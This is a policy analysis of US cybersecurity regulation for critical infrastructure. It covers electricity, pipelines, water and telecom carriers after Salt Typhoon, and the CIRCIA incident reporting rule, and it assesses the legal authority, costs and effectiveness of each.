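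Under the act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that grew out of the industry's reliability council, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. A drafting team made up largely of utility staff prepares the text, which then needs a two-thirds vote in a ballot weighted by industry segment so that the big utilities cannot outvote everybody else.

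The cybersecurity rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact according to how badly their failure could disturb the grid, with the strictest requirements for the first two groups. For example, operators of systems in those two groups must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way, which helps operators that cannot stop their equipment.

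NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies. Their auditors examine records and interview staff, and they audit companies that direct the transmission grid at least every three years. A regional body that finds a violation can propose a fine and a plan for fixing the problem, subject to review by NERC and FERC. The maximum fine by law is more than $1 million per violation per day.

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement, then the largest for cybersecurity violations, with a company it did not name. The settlement covered 127 violations, many of them long-running, and NERC rated 13 as serious. The press identified the company as Duke Energy. If that is right, the fine equaled about four hours of the company's revenue, so the duty to fix the problems probably mattered more than the money. Since 2020 FERC and NERC have kept the details of such cases confidential to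 avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot tell whether the fines work.

FERC has kept adding to the standards. In June 2025 it approved one that requires monitoring inside a utility's network, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). Such monitoring could help catch an intruder like Volt Typhoon that has already passed the outer defenses. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the standards on supply-chain risks within 18 months of the order taking effect.

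FERC issued two more orders in March 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves a standard for low-impact facilities, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do great damage. The standard will require these facilities to authenticate remote users, among other controls, but it is not yet in force. *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) updates eleven standards for utilities that run several virtual computers on one machine. NERC had asked for these changes in July 2024, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A process that takes nearly four years can suit equipment that lasts for twenty, but it is too slow to keep up with new methods of attack.

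The 2005 act also leaves out local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes. A state may regulate the security of these lines, but NERC cannot.

### Pipelines: emergency orders after Colonial

For years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave pipeline companies voluntary guidelines and did not track who followed them. Starting in 2020, it also tried to arrange a voluntary security review of the Colonial Pipeline Company, which postponed the review because of the pandemic and an office move.

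On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its office computers. The criminals, who worked with the DarkSide group, had logged in through a disused remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline because it could not be sure the malware would stay out of the control systems. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline after five days. By then drivers had emptied gas stations across the Southeast, so much of the harm fell on people who had no say in how Colonial secured its remote logins.

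TSA already had the legal power to respond. A law passed after the attacks of September 2001 lets it issue security directives without the usual public comment when it decides they are needed immediately to protect transportation. A board of senior officials has to ratify a directive for it to last more than 90 days. TSA issued the first pipeline directive within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. The directive required critical pipeline companies to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and look for gaps in their defenses. The board ratified it on 3 July (DHS, *Ratification of Security Directive*, 2021).

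A second directive, in July 2021, prescribed specific measures and deadlines. Pipeline companies complained that parts of it suited office networks better than operational technology, where a hurried patch or password change can stop a pump. A year later, TSA (2022) reissued the directive, replacing the prescriptive measures with "performance-based" ones. Each company now proposes how it will separate its networks, control access and monitor for intruders. Once TSA approves the plan, the company has to carry it out, test its incident response every year and show TSA its records on request.

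This gives companies flexibility but makes TSA's job harder, because each plan needs an inspector who understands that company's pipeline. According to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), TSA expects about 100 companies to spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, including a voluntary review program. That is about 800 hours per company, or twenty weeks of full-time work for one employee.

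The directives are temporary, and TSA has been renewing them about once a year. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for 293 operators, including 115 pipelines, 73 freight railroads and 34 passenger railroads and transit agencies. Most would have to compare their security every year with a target profile based on NIST's framework, which would make NIST's voluntary practices part of a binding requirement. The other 71 operators, which are bus companies, would only have to report incidents. *TSA official* (Livesay, 2024) reports that companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information influenced what the rule would require them to submit.

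TSA had still not finished the rule in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for fiscal year 2026, covering driver's licenses, drones and the vetting of transport workers, but not the rule. More than five years after Colonial, pipeline security still depends on emergency orders that a future administration could allow to expire.

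### Water: an old inspection with a new question

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no comparable emergency power, so in March 2023 it tried to use an existing inspection. States regularly carry out sanitary surveys of water systems, inspecting things like wells, pumps and treatment. The EPA issued a memorandum interpreting its existing regulations to mean that these surveys must also cover the cybersecurity of operational technology. Utilities would have had to fix serious weaknesses that the inspectors found. MeriTalk reports that the EPA was the first agency to try adding cybersecurity to existing rules in this way, a central idea of President Biden's 2023 cyber strategy.

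In April, Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri asked a federal appeals court to strike down the memorandum. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said it would raise water bills in small towns, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023). Two water associations joined the case, arguing that Congress had already set up a different process for water cybersecurity and that the EPA had skipped the public consultation required for a new rule (AWWA, 2023).

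The second argument was strong because an agency can use a memorandum to explain an existing legal duty, but generally has to propose a new duty and take comments before creating it. The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July 2023. The EPA withdrew it in October because of the litigation, as Fox (2023) told the states in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The court never gave a final ruling on whether the EPA had the power it claimed.

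The EPA then asked states to do the same checks voluntarily, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2024 the agency and the White House asked governors for plans to protect their water systems. The EPA still had one binding requirement to enforce, which the associations had pointed to. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to certify every five years that they have done so. The smallest of these systems most recently had to certify by 30 June 2026. The law doesn't require utilities to fix the problems they find, and many have not done the assessment properly. In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the law.

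Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in 2024 and again in 2025 to give the water sector its own version of NERC. Utilities would help draft binding standards, and the EPA would approve them. The American Water Works Association, one of the two associations that had fought the memorandum, supports the idea. The industry's position depended heavily on who would write the standards, as the Chamber of Commerce's position on NIST's framework had.

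### The three sectors compared

| | Electricity | Pipelines | Water (2023 memorandum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 2005 act that names cybersecurity | 2001 act that allows emergency security directives | EPA's reading of its existing inspection rules |
| Drafter | NERC, with utilities voting | TSA, though companies write their own plans | EPA |
| Inspector | Regional bodies under NERC | TSA | State sanitary inspectors |
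| Sanction | Fines of up to $1 million or more per violation per day | Civil penalties | State action if a utility left a serious weakness unfixed |
| Measured effect | Violations counted, attacks prevented unknown | Paperwork hours estimated, attacks prevented unknown | None, since the court suspended it after four months |

The last row is disappointing after almost two decades of mandatory standards for the grid. Auditors can show from their records that utilities do more of what the standards require, but nobody can measure how many intrusions this has stopped, for the same reasons that nobody can measure the effect of the voluntary framework. The case for compelling security in these sectors therefore rests on the size of the harm to outsiders and on how little companies like Colonial did when security was optional.

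### Paperwork and small operators

The electricity standards, which require utilities to check for patches at least every 35 days, show how compliance can become box-ticking. A utility may have a perfect record while understanding little of what it reads, yet break the rule by checking a day late even if no patch came out. But a deadline does make someone check, and a routine, compulsory inventory should find things like Colonial's forgotten account.

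Regulators have mostly responded by requiring results and letting companies choose the method. This creates a different problem, because companies may use the flexibility to excuse themselves. FERC raised this concern about NERC's 2026 revisions, which qualified several requirements with the words "per system capability". It approved the more flexible standards but told NERC to keep overseeing how companies use such exceptions.

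Cost is a more serious objection for small operators. The congressional researchers estimate that TSA's proposed rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year per operator, though the bus companies would pay far less. A large pipeline company can afford $730,000 a year. TSA also leaves small firms out by choosing which pipelines count as critical, and NERC requires less of low-impact facilities.

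The EPA could not avoid small operators as easily, because most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are small. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) says the memorandum would have "significantly raised water prices" in small and rural systems but gives no figure. Many fixes, such as replacing a default password, cost almost nothing. Others, such as separating the pump controls from the office network, could use up a small town's whole maintenance budget. The memorandum left both to the utility. A rule that required the cheap fixes and subsidized the expensive ones would have been easier to defend.

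### Overlapping rules and attempts to harmonize them

A company can also face several regulators at once. Suppose hackers break into a port fuel terminal whose operator also runs a pipeline. Under a Coast Guard rule in force since July 2025, the operator has to report the attack to the National Response Center "without delay". TSA's proposed rule would require a report to CISA within 24 hours, and the cross-sector reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 would require one within 72 hours. The three rules also define a reportable incident differently, so the operator's lawyers might have to decide whether the attack qualifies under each one while its engineers are still trying to remove the intruder.

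All three agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, which makes the inconsistency hard to excuse. Some industry participants told GAO in 2025 that compliance takes up to half of their cybersecurity staff's time. That figure is the top of the range from discussion panels, not an average, and nobody knows how many facilities fall under all three rules. But even a much smaller share of staff time would be wasted if it went to sending the same facts to different offices.

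Some differences between sectors' rules are arguably worth keeping, because a ship's navigation failure has little in common with a bank outage and a single definition could fit both badly. This is a better argument for different security measures than for different forms and deadlines for reporting the same break-in.

One remedy is reciprocity, in which an agency accepts another agency's audit or incident report. The draft cross-sector rule exempts companies that already make a "substantially similar" report elsewhere, but critics say the standard is so strict that few existing reports would qualify. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said Congress had wanted one rule to replace the others, not add to them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing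 New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that CISA sent its final version of the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

A Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would set up a committee under the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity adviser, to write baseline requirements for all regulators. An agency could consult the committee and then ignore it, and the bill would not change existing rules. Congress could make the committee's decisions binding, but independent regulators such as FERC would then lose some of their independence from the White House.

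### Loper Bright and new readings of old laws

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old doctrine of Chevron deference. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have preferred another. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still give an agency discretion if it says so.

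The decision matters most when an agency bases a cybersecurity requirement on a law written for another purpose, as the Federal Communications Commission did in January 2025 with a 1994 wiretapping law. It doesn't explain the defeat of the water memorandum, which the court suspended a year before the decision. That memorandum interpreted the EPA's own regulations, and courts review such interpretations under a separate doctrine. But if the EPA now wrote a full regulation, it would have to convince judges that the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets it require protection against hackers. Opponents would reply that Congress considered the subject in 2018 and chose self-assessment.

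FERC's authority is much less vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the 2005 act mentions cybersecurity by name. TSA's is somewhere in between. Its statute is broad, but a pipeline company could argue that a power to act immediately does not cover an order that TSA has renewed for five years. A permanent rule would answer that argument, but not any doubt about whether the statute covers cybersecurity in such detail. Crawford's water bill would settle the equivalent question for the EPA, because Congress would have granted the authority explicitly.

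## Securing telephone networks after Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon breaches have been the hardest test so far of voluntary cooperation on cyber defense. Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, spent years inside the networks of some of the largest American telephone carriers. These companies can afford security that a small water utility may not be able to, and they have exchanged security information with federal agencies for decades. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required them to secure their networks. Ten months later, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling and relied on the carriers' promises instead.

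### What the intruders reached

The intrusions became public in September 2024. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers obtained call detail records, which show whom a person spoke to, when, for how long and from where. In some cases they also intercepted audio and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Senator Chuck Schumer, members of Kamala Harris's staff, and Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice president.

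The hackers also got into systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, and the FBI confirmed in 2025 that the hackers had copied some of the information in them. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the numbers American investigators are tapping to learn which of its agents are under suspicion.

Published counts of the victims differ, mostly because they cover different groups at different times. The FCC's November 2025 order still counted at least eight American communications companies, although the White House had added a ninth in December 2024. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Veon and MeetKai, US Senate, T-Mobile US* names seven of the nine: Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, Spectrum, Lumen, Consolidated Communications and Windstream. T-Mobile says it shut the hackers out before they reached sensitive customer data. In August 2025, American agencies said the wider campaign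 had hit at least 200 organizations in the United States and reached 80 countries. Those 200 organizations include victims outside telecommunications, so Jacobs is probably wrong to report, in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*, that the hackers penetrated more than 200 phone and internet providers.

Nobody has published the date of the first break-in. The Record describes the access as lasting years. American and allied agencies traced overlapping activity around the world back to at least 2021 in a joint advisory published in 2025.

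Customers noticed nothing in that time. The harm fell mainly on the government and on the people whose calls and movements the hackers recorded, rather than on the carriers. A customer could hardly detect this harm, let alone prove it in court.

### The weaknesses they used

The hackers relied on publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the order that withdrew the January ruling. They did not need zero-days (undisclosed flaws). A patch for one of the router flaws on the agencies' list had been available since 2018.

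Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025) reports that, according to the agencies' advisory, the hackers focused on major carriers' large backbone routers and on edge routers, which connect a carrier to its customers and to other networks. They often changed a router's settings to keep their access, then used trusted connections to move into other networks. Installing every update fixes the original flaw but doesn't undo those changes, so the hackers can still have access to a fully patched router.

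Biden administration officials said the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China if the carriers had followed minimum practices. These included secure configurations, prompt patching, monitoring for unusual behavior and multifactor authentication (a second login step) for administrators. A White House official said that at one carrier, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

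In June 2022, the government received a report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks and said that outsiders could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). CISA withheld the report for four years, and it came out through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks.

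That is optimistic. One of the weaknesses in the report was in SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to route calls and messages to each other. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use SS7 to get in, though one said they used it for some early reconnaissance. Congress had also rejected even voluntary standards in 2012, despite public warnings from senior officials. Still, secrecy kept legislators and customers from asking the carriers what they were doing about the problems.

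### What section 105 of CALEA says

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 because changes in telephone technology threatened the government's ability to wiretap. Section 103 requires carriers to build their networks so they can comply with lawful surveillance orders. Since somebody could misuse that capability, section 105 restricts who can turn it on.

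Under section 105, a carrier must "ensure" that any interception of communications "effected within its switching premises" (the places that house its call-routing equipment) can start only with a court order or other lawful authorization. One of the carrier's employees must also take part. The same restrictions apply to call-identifying information, the dialing and signaling data that show where a call comes from and where it goes.

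Section 105 clearly requires a carrier to stop its technician from tapping a phone for a detective who has no warrant. If a hacker abroad steals an administrator's password and turns on the same tap, the carrier has arguably failed to ensure that only authorized taps can start, but the section never mentions hackers or passwords. The FCC's rules under section 105, written long before Salt Typhoon, mostly concerned how carriers' staff handle wiretaps.

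### The January 2025 ruling and the proposed rules

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC adopted the broader interpretation. It reasoned that if carriers must ensure that *only* authorized interceptions occur, they must prevent all unauthorized ones, whoever carries them out. A carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic practices such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication. Failing to patch known vulnerabilities would also appear to violate it. The ruling took effect immediately, and the public had no opportunity to comment beforehand.

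The FCC also proposed detailed rules for a much larger group that included broadcasters, cable and satellite companies, and providers of 911 service. Each company would write, update and carry out a plan for managing its cybersecurity and supply-chain risks. It would certify the plan every year through the FCC's system for reporting network outages, according to the National Law Review. A company could use NIST's framework for its plan. The FCC already required similar plans from carriers that received certain rural subsidies.

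Trade associations for wireless (CTIA), cable (NCTA) and broadband (USTelecom) companies petitioned the FCC on 18 February to rescind the ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast, they argued that it misread the statute's plain language, skipped the required public comment and was "arbitrary and capricious". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposed the petition.

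On 16 October the associations sent the FCC a letter listing what carriers had done since the attacks. Two weeks later the FCC released a draft order granting their request. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, urged the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to drop the plan, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Carr, who had dissented from the January ruling, and Commissioner Olivia Trusty, a fellow Republican, approved the order on 20 November. Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, voted against it. The order revoked the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules. The FCC had never published those rules in the Federal Register, so the public comment period had not begun.

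### The majority's legal case

Carr and Trusty argued that the FCC had no power to enforce section 105 directly. It can punish violations of rules it writes under CALEA, but the act appears to leave violations of the statute itself to the courts. The January ruling contained no rules, so the FCC could have declared that a carrier was breaking the law without being able to fine it.

They also relied on the words "within its switching premises". The January ruling called for basic security across the whole company, including office computers and customer websites, because an intruder can enter there and move on to the switches. Such attacks often work this way, but Congress wrote the limit to switching premises into the law. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to defer to the FCC's broader reading.

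The order's last main legal point was that courts define interception as capturing a communication in transit. On this reading, hackers who listened to a live call intercepted it, but those who copied stored information did not. The section's separate protection for call-identifying information might cover some stored call records, but the majority read that protection narrowly too.

These are good arguments against the ruling, although no court has tested them. They are weaker arguments for doing nothing more under CALEA. The majority agreed that the FCC can write rules to implement section 105 after public comment. A rule limited to wiretap systems and the accounts that control them would have been consistent with much of the majority's interpretation.

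### The majority's practical case

The order calls the January duty vague because carriers had to prevent every unauthorized interception but were not told which weaknesses to fix first. The majority also objected that the duty was the same for every carrier, regardless of size or risk. In a joint statement that Jacobs describes, the trade groups added that such rules could divert security staff from live intrusions to paperwork.

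Some of the majority's reasoning is unconvincing. A carrier of any size can change its default passwords, and the proposed rules would have let each company write its own plan. The majority also said the ruling did not respond to the nature of the threat, but it found in its own order that the hackers had used known flaws, and prompt patching is an obvious response to those.

The trade groups made a better argument in October, when they warned that the ruling would undermine cooperation. If the law requires a carrier to prevent all unauthorized interceptions, a carrier that reports one may be admitting a violation. The groups said that some carriers had quickly shared threat indicators from Salt Typhoon with federal agencies, which then helped other carriers remove intruders. A rule requiring specific precautions could reduce the risk of reporting, because a carrier that had taken them could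 disclose a break-in without admitting a violation.

The majority still supported some regulation. The FCC kept a rule requiring applicants for submarine cable landing licenses to certify that they have cybersecurity plans and will carry them out. It also barred laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries from testing equipment for American approval. The majority said these rules had clear legal authority, addressed specific threats and followed public comment. But the cable rule requires much the same kind of plan that the withdrawn proposal would have required from carriers on land.

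### What the carriers promised

The FCC's order summarizes what carriers committed to in their associations' October letter. The commitments include faster patching, updated access controls, reviews of remote access, better searches for hidden intruders and regular checks of activity logs. Carriers also said they were disabling unnecessary outbound connections, which makes it harder for an intruder to move through a network, and adding stronger security terms to suppliers' contracts. Leading providers set up an information sharing center, the C2 ISAC, and security chiefs from American and Canadian carriers created their own forum.

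| | January 2025 ruling | Proposed rules | Carriers' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | All carriers under CALEA | Carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies, 911 providers and others | Carriers that choose to take part; the order doesn't list them |
| What it asks | Prevent all unauthorized interception | Write, update and carry out a risk plan | Take steps such as faster patching, "where practical" |
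| Who checks | Nobody assigned to do so | Each company certifies its plan to the FCC every year | Nobody outside the company |
| What follows a failure | Possibly a court order | FCC penalties | No penalty |
| How it can end | A vote of the FCC | A new rulemaking | A company's own decision |

The steps on the list address many of the weaknesses the hackers used, and carriers that take all of them will be harder to attack. But the order often attributes the steps to "some carriers" and gives no deadlines. It sets no speed for accelerated patching, so a carrier that cut its delay from a year to eleven months could claim to have accelerated. The summary doesn't mention multifactor authentication by name, although it was one of the basic practices in the January ruling.

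The FCC cited no inspection or independent test to support the associations' account. Some carriers attend regular briefings with the FCC and intelligence agencies, where officials can ask questions but do not conduct audits. A company could face penalties for lying to the FCC in a filing, but if it truthfully described its patching in October 2025 and slowed it a year later, it would break no promise that the FCC can enforce.

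Carriers' security promises hold only while each carrier gains by keeping them, as in Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm game. If most of the harm falls on the people being spied on, a carrier may save money by letting its security weaken, and its partners may not find out until an intruder arrives through a trusted connection. Carriers had strong reasons to spend on security in the year after a famous attack, so their record in that year is weak evidence of what they will do in five years.

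### Gomez's dissent

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* called the commitments "handshake agreements without teeth". Gomez supported cooperation as part of a strategy but objected that the majority had set no standards or milestones and had given the public no way to know whether its approach was working. The gaps in the table support her objection.

The order lists duties that carriers already have, such as reporting serious incidents to investors and complying with state data-security laws. Gomez replied that this list shows the FCC accepts the need for requirements, but that none of these had fixed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. She said the submarine-cable rule would not have stopped the attack either.

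Her legal argument is thinner. She says that the word "ensure" in section 105 creates a duty to protect against hackers and that the Communications Act lets the FCC implement it. She quotes the phrase about switching premises but doesn't explain how it could cover a whole company, and she doesn't address the majority's point about enforcing a ruling without rules. She also claims that the vote left Americans less protected than on the day the breach was discovered, but the January ruling had not been issued then, and some carriers have since improved their security.

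But Gomez had proposed a solution to most of these problems. She offered to work with the majority on a bipartisan rulemaking that would clarify the requirements and take public comment. This would have addressed the majority's criticisms that the January ruling was vague and lacked public comment, but the majority declined. It is hard to see what it would have lost by at least asking for comments.

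### Are the hackers gone?

AT&T and Verizon say their networks are secure, but outsiders have no good way to check. In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked both companies for documents showing that they had removed the hackers. In a February 2026 letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026), she wrote that the companies pointed to reviews by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, but refused to hand them over and intervened to stop Mandiant from releasing them. AT&T declined to comment. Cantwell asked for a hearing with both chief executives, but the office of Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that the committee had already covered Salt Typhoon in December.

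A company has reason not to publish such a report, which could help attackers and plaintiffs, but the companies could have shown it to senators in confidence. A federal review board might have provided an independent assessment, but Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating the intrusions.

The FCC said in its order that some of the vulnerabilities Salt Typhoon targeted were "still being exploited", but did not say whether this was happening at American carriers. Public evidence proves neither that the hackers are out of the networks nor that they have returned. The carriers' silence is consistent with either, which is the main difficulty with judging a voluntary program by its participants' statements.

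### Action against China and its equipment

The government has also tried to penalize China for the attacks. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved in Salt Typhoon. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, to protect a trade truce.

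The FCC has meanwhile kept adding foreign products to its list of equipment that poses a security risk: drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July, according to Mondaq's *New Proposed Bipartisan Legislation Would Revise How Products Are Placed*. In August a House committee found that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom still had a presence in American networks after the FCC revoked or denied their authorizations, and it asked Congress to widen the FCC's powers (Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026)).

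*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of those companies' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. This is weak evidence that the company was involved, since internet traffic crosses many networks. Removing Chinese equipment may prevent other kinds of spying, but the flaws on the agencies' Salt Typhoon list were in products from American manufacturers such as Cisco, and banning foreign routers doesn't make carriers patch those products.

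States have mostly moved in the same direction. Colorado requires companies to remove federally banned equipment from critical telecommunications infrastructure, and legislators in Arizona and Nebraska have proposed their own bans, according to Hogan Lovells' *Breaking down state legislative efforts in telecom security* (2026). Texas sued several equipment makers in February 2026. None of these measures replaces the requirements for carriers that the FCC withdrew.

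### Two bills for the carriers

Congress could give the FCC the clear authority that the majority found it lacked. Sen. Ron Wyden's *Secure American Communications Act* would require the FCC to write specific security rules under CALEA, in consultation with CISA and the Director of National Intelligence. Carriers would have to test their systems every year, fix the problems they found and hire an independent auditor. The bill would answer most of the majority's legal objections, though carriers would presumably still object to the cost.

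Cruz and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chose a voluntary approach in September 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would create a working group in the Commerce Department made up of federal agencies, carriers, suppliers and independent experts. The group would have 18 months to write best practices for the industry and would review them every two years. Independent assessors could then certify carriers that follow them. Cruz said this would avoid "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated".

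Warner's support for the bill is a considerable concession, because on the day of the FCC's vote he said that voluntary measures alone had not been enough to keep out state-sponsored hackers (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). The bill would improve on the carriers' current promises because an outsider would check a certified carrier's work, much as the July 2012 bill would have done for other infrastructure. But certification would be voluntary, so a carrier that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

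The bill would also limit companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, which calls the proposal dangerous. Some legal protection might persuade more carriers to submit to an assessment. But with the FCC's ruling gone, lawsuits and state attorneys general are among the few remaining ways to hold a careless carrier responsible, and Congress would be weakening both in exchange for a voluntary certificate.

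## Collecting incident reports and investigating failures

AT&T and Verizon could keep reviews of the attacks on them from senators because companies largely decide what to tell the government about an attack. To change this, President Biden ordered the creation of a board in 2021 to investigate the worst attacks, and Congress passed a law in 2022 to make companies report serious ones. By late 2026, the Trump administration had dismissed the board's members, and the reporting duty had still not taken effect.

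### Why nobody knows how many attacks occur

In 2022 FBI agents spent months inside the network of the ransomware gang Hive, where they could see whom it was attacking. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. The rate may differ for other gangs, but few investigators have been able to compare reports with a criminal's own records.

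Suppose reports of ransomware rise from 1,000 one year to 1,500 the next. If 20 percent of victims report in both years, attacks have risen from 5,000 to 7,500. But if the share who report has risen to 30 percent, there were 5,000 attacks in both years. Officials who see only the reports cannot tell which happened. The reports are also a skewed sample, because a hospital that turns away ambulances cannot hide an attack, while a parts manufacturer that quickly pays the ransom often can.

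### What the 2022 act requires

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write a rule making operators report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA is to use the reports to help victims, look for trends across sectors and warn other operators.

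CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organizations. It would apply to any organization in the sixteen sectors that is too large to count as a small business under federal standards, and to some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals and communications providers. An incident would count as substantial if, for example, it seriously disrupted operations or safety. Companies would have to report a ransom payment even if the attack behind it was too minor to report by itself (Mondaq).

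CISA could not fine a company for failing to report an attack. If it suspected that one had gone unreported, it would first ask the company for information, and could issue a subpoena if it got no adequate answer within 72 hours. The Justice Department could then take the company to court. Federal contractors could also lose government business.

If a company reports on time, the public cannot obtain its report through records requests, and regulators cannot use the report as evidence against it. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks points out that these protections do not cover the attack itself or anything a company hands over under subpoena (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A company therefore has good reason to report before CISA asks.

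### A ransomware attack hour by hour

The table follows an attack on a hypothetical publicly traded hospital company, assuming the 2024 proposal is in force. It includes the separate duty to inform investors.

| Time | What happens | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. (hour 0) | Malware starts encrypting files | Nothing, since nobody has noticed |
| Monday, 7 a.m. (hour 5) | Nurses cannot open patient records, and technicians suspect a faulty server | Nothing yet |
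| Monday, 10 a.m. (hour 8) | An engineer finds a ransom note, and the hospitals divert ambulances | A report to CISA by 10 a.m. on Thursday |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. (hour 61) | Executives conclude that the attack will matter to investors | A public disclosure by the following Tuesday |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. (hour 78) | The company reports to CISA, still unsure how the gang got in | Updates when it learns something important |
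| Friday, 10 a.m. (hour 104) | The company pays the ransom | A report of the payment by 10 a.m. on Saturday |
| Three weeks later | Investigators find that the gang entered through an unpatched remote-login server 60 days before the attack | An updated report to CISA |

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened, so an intruder can stay hidden for months before it begins. If a gang attacks one hospital on Monday and another on Tuesday, a report filed at the 72-hour deadline comes too late to warn the second hospital. The European Union requires a first warning within 24 hours, but on Monday the first hospital's company could tell CISA little beyond the text of the ransom note.

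The company would have to keep its records of the attack for two years, but that may not help investigators reconstruct how the attack began. Zack Finstad of the security company Logically told Infosecurity Magazine that some systems keep only 30 days of information. If its systems did, the hospital would have lost the records from the gang's first month inside before anyone knew to save them.

### Industry's objections and the missed dates

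Companies objected that CISA's proposed incident reporting rule covered too many of them, duplicated other agencies' rules, asked victims for too much sensitive information and would overwhelm the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The proposal would duplicate some existing reporting. About 72,000 of the 316,000 organizations are defense contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon. A council that CIRCIA set up to reduce such overlap counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force in 2023. The proposal would exempt companies that report to another agency only if that agency had an agreement with CISA to share the reports.

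The concern that CISA would receive too many reports is less convincing. In its 2024 proposed rule, CISA predicted about 210,000 reports through 2033, or roughly 26,000 a year if reporting had begun in 2026. CISA said it triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025 without the rule in effect. However, the required reports would be longer, and CISA has lost a third of its staff since making that prediction. If it cannot analyze the reports, companies will have to file them without receiving the warnings that are supposed to justify the requirement.

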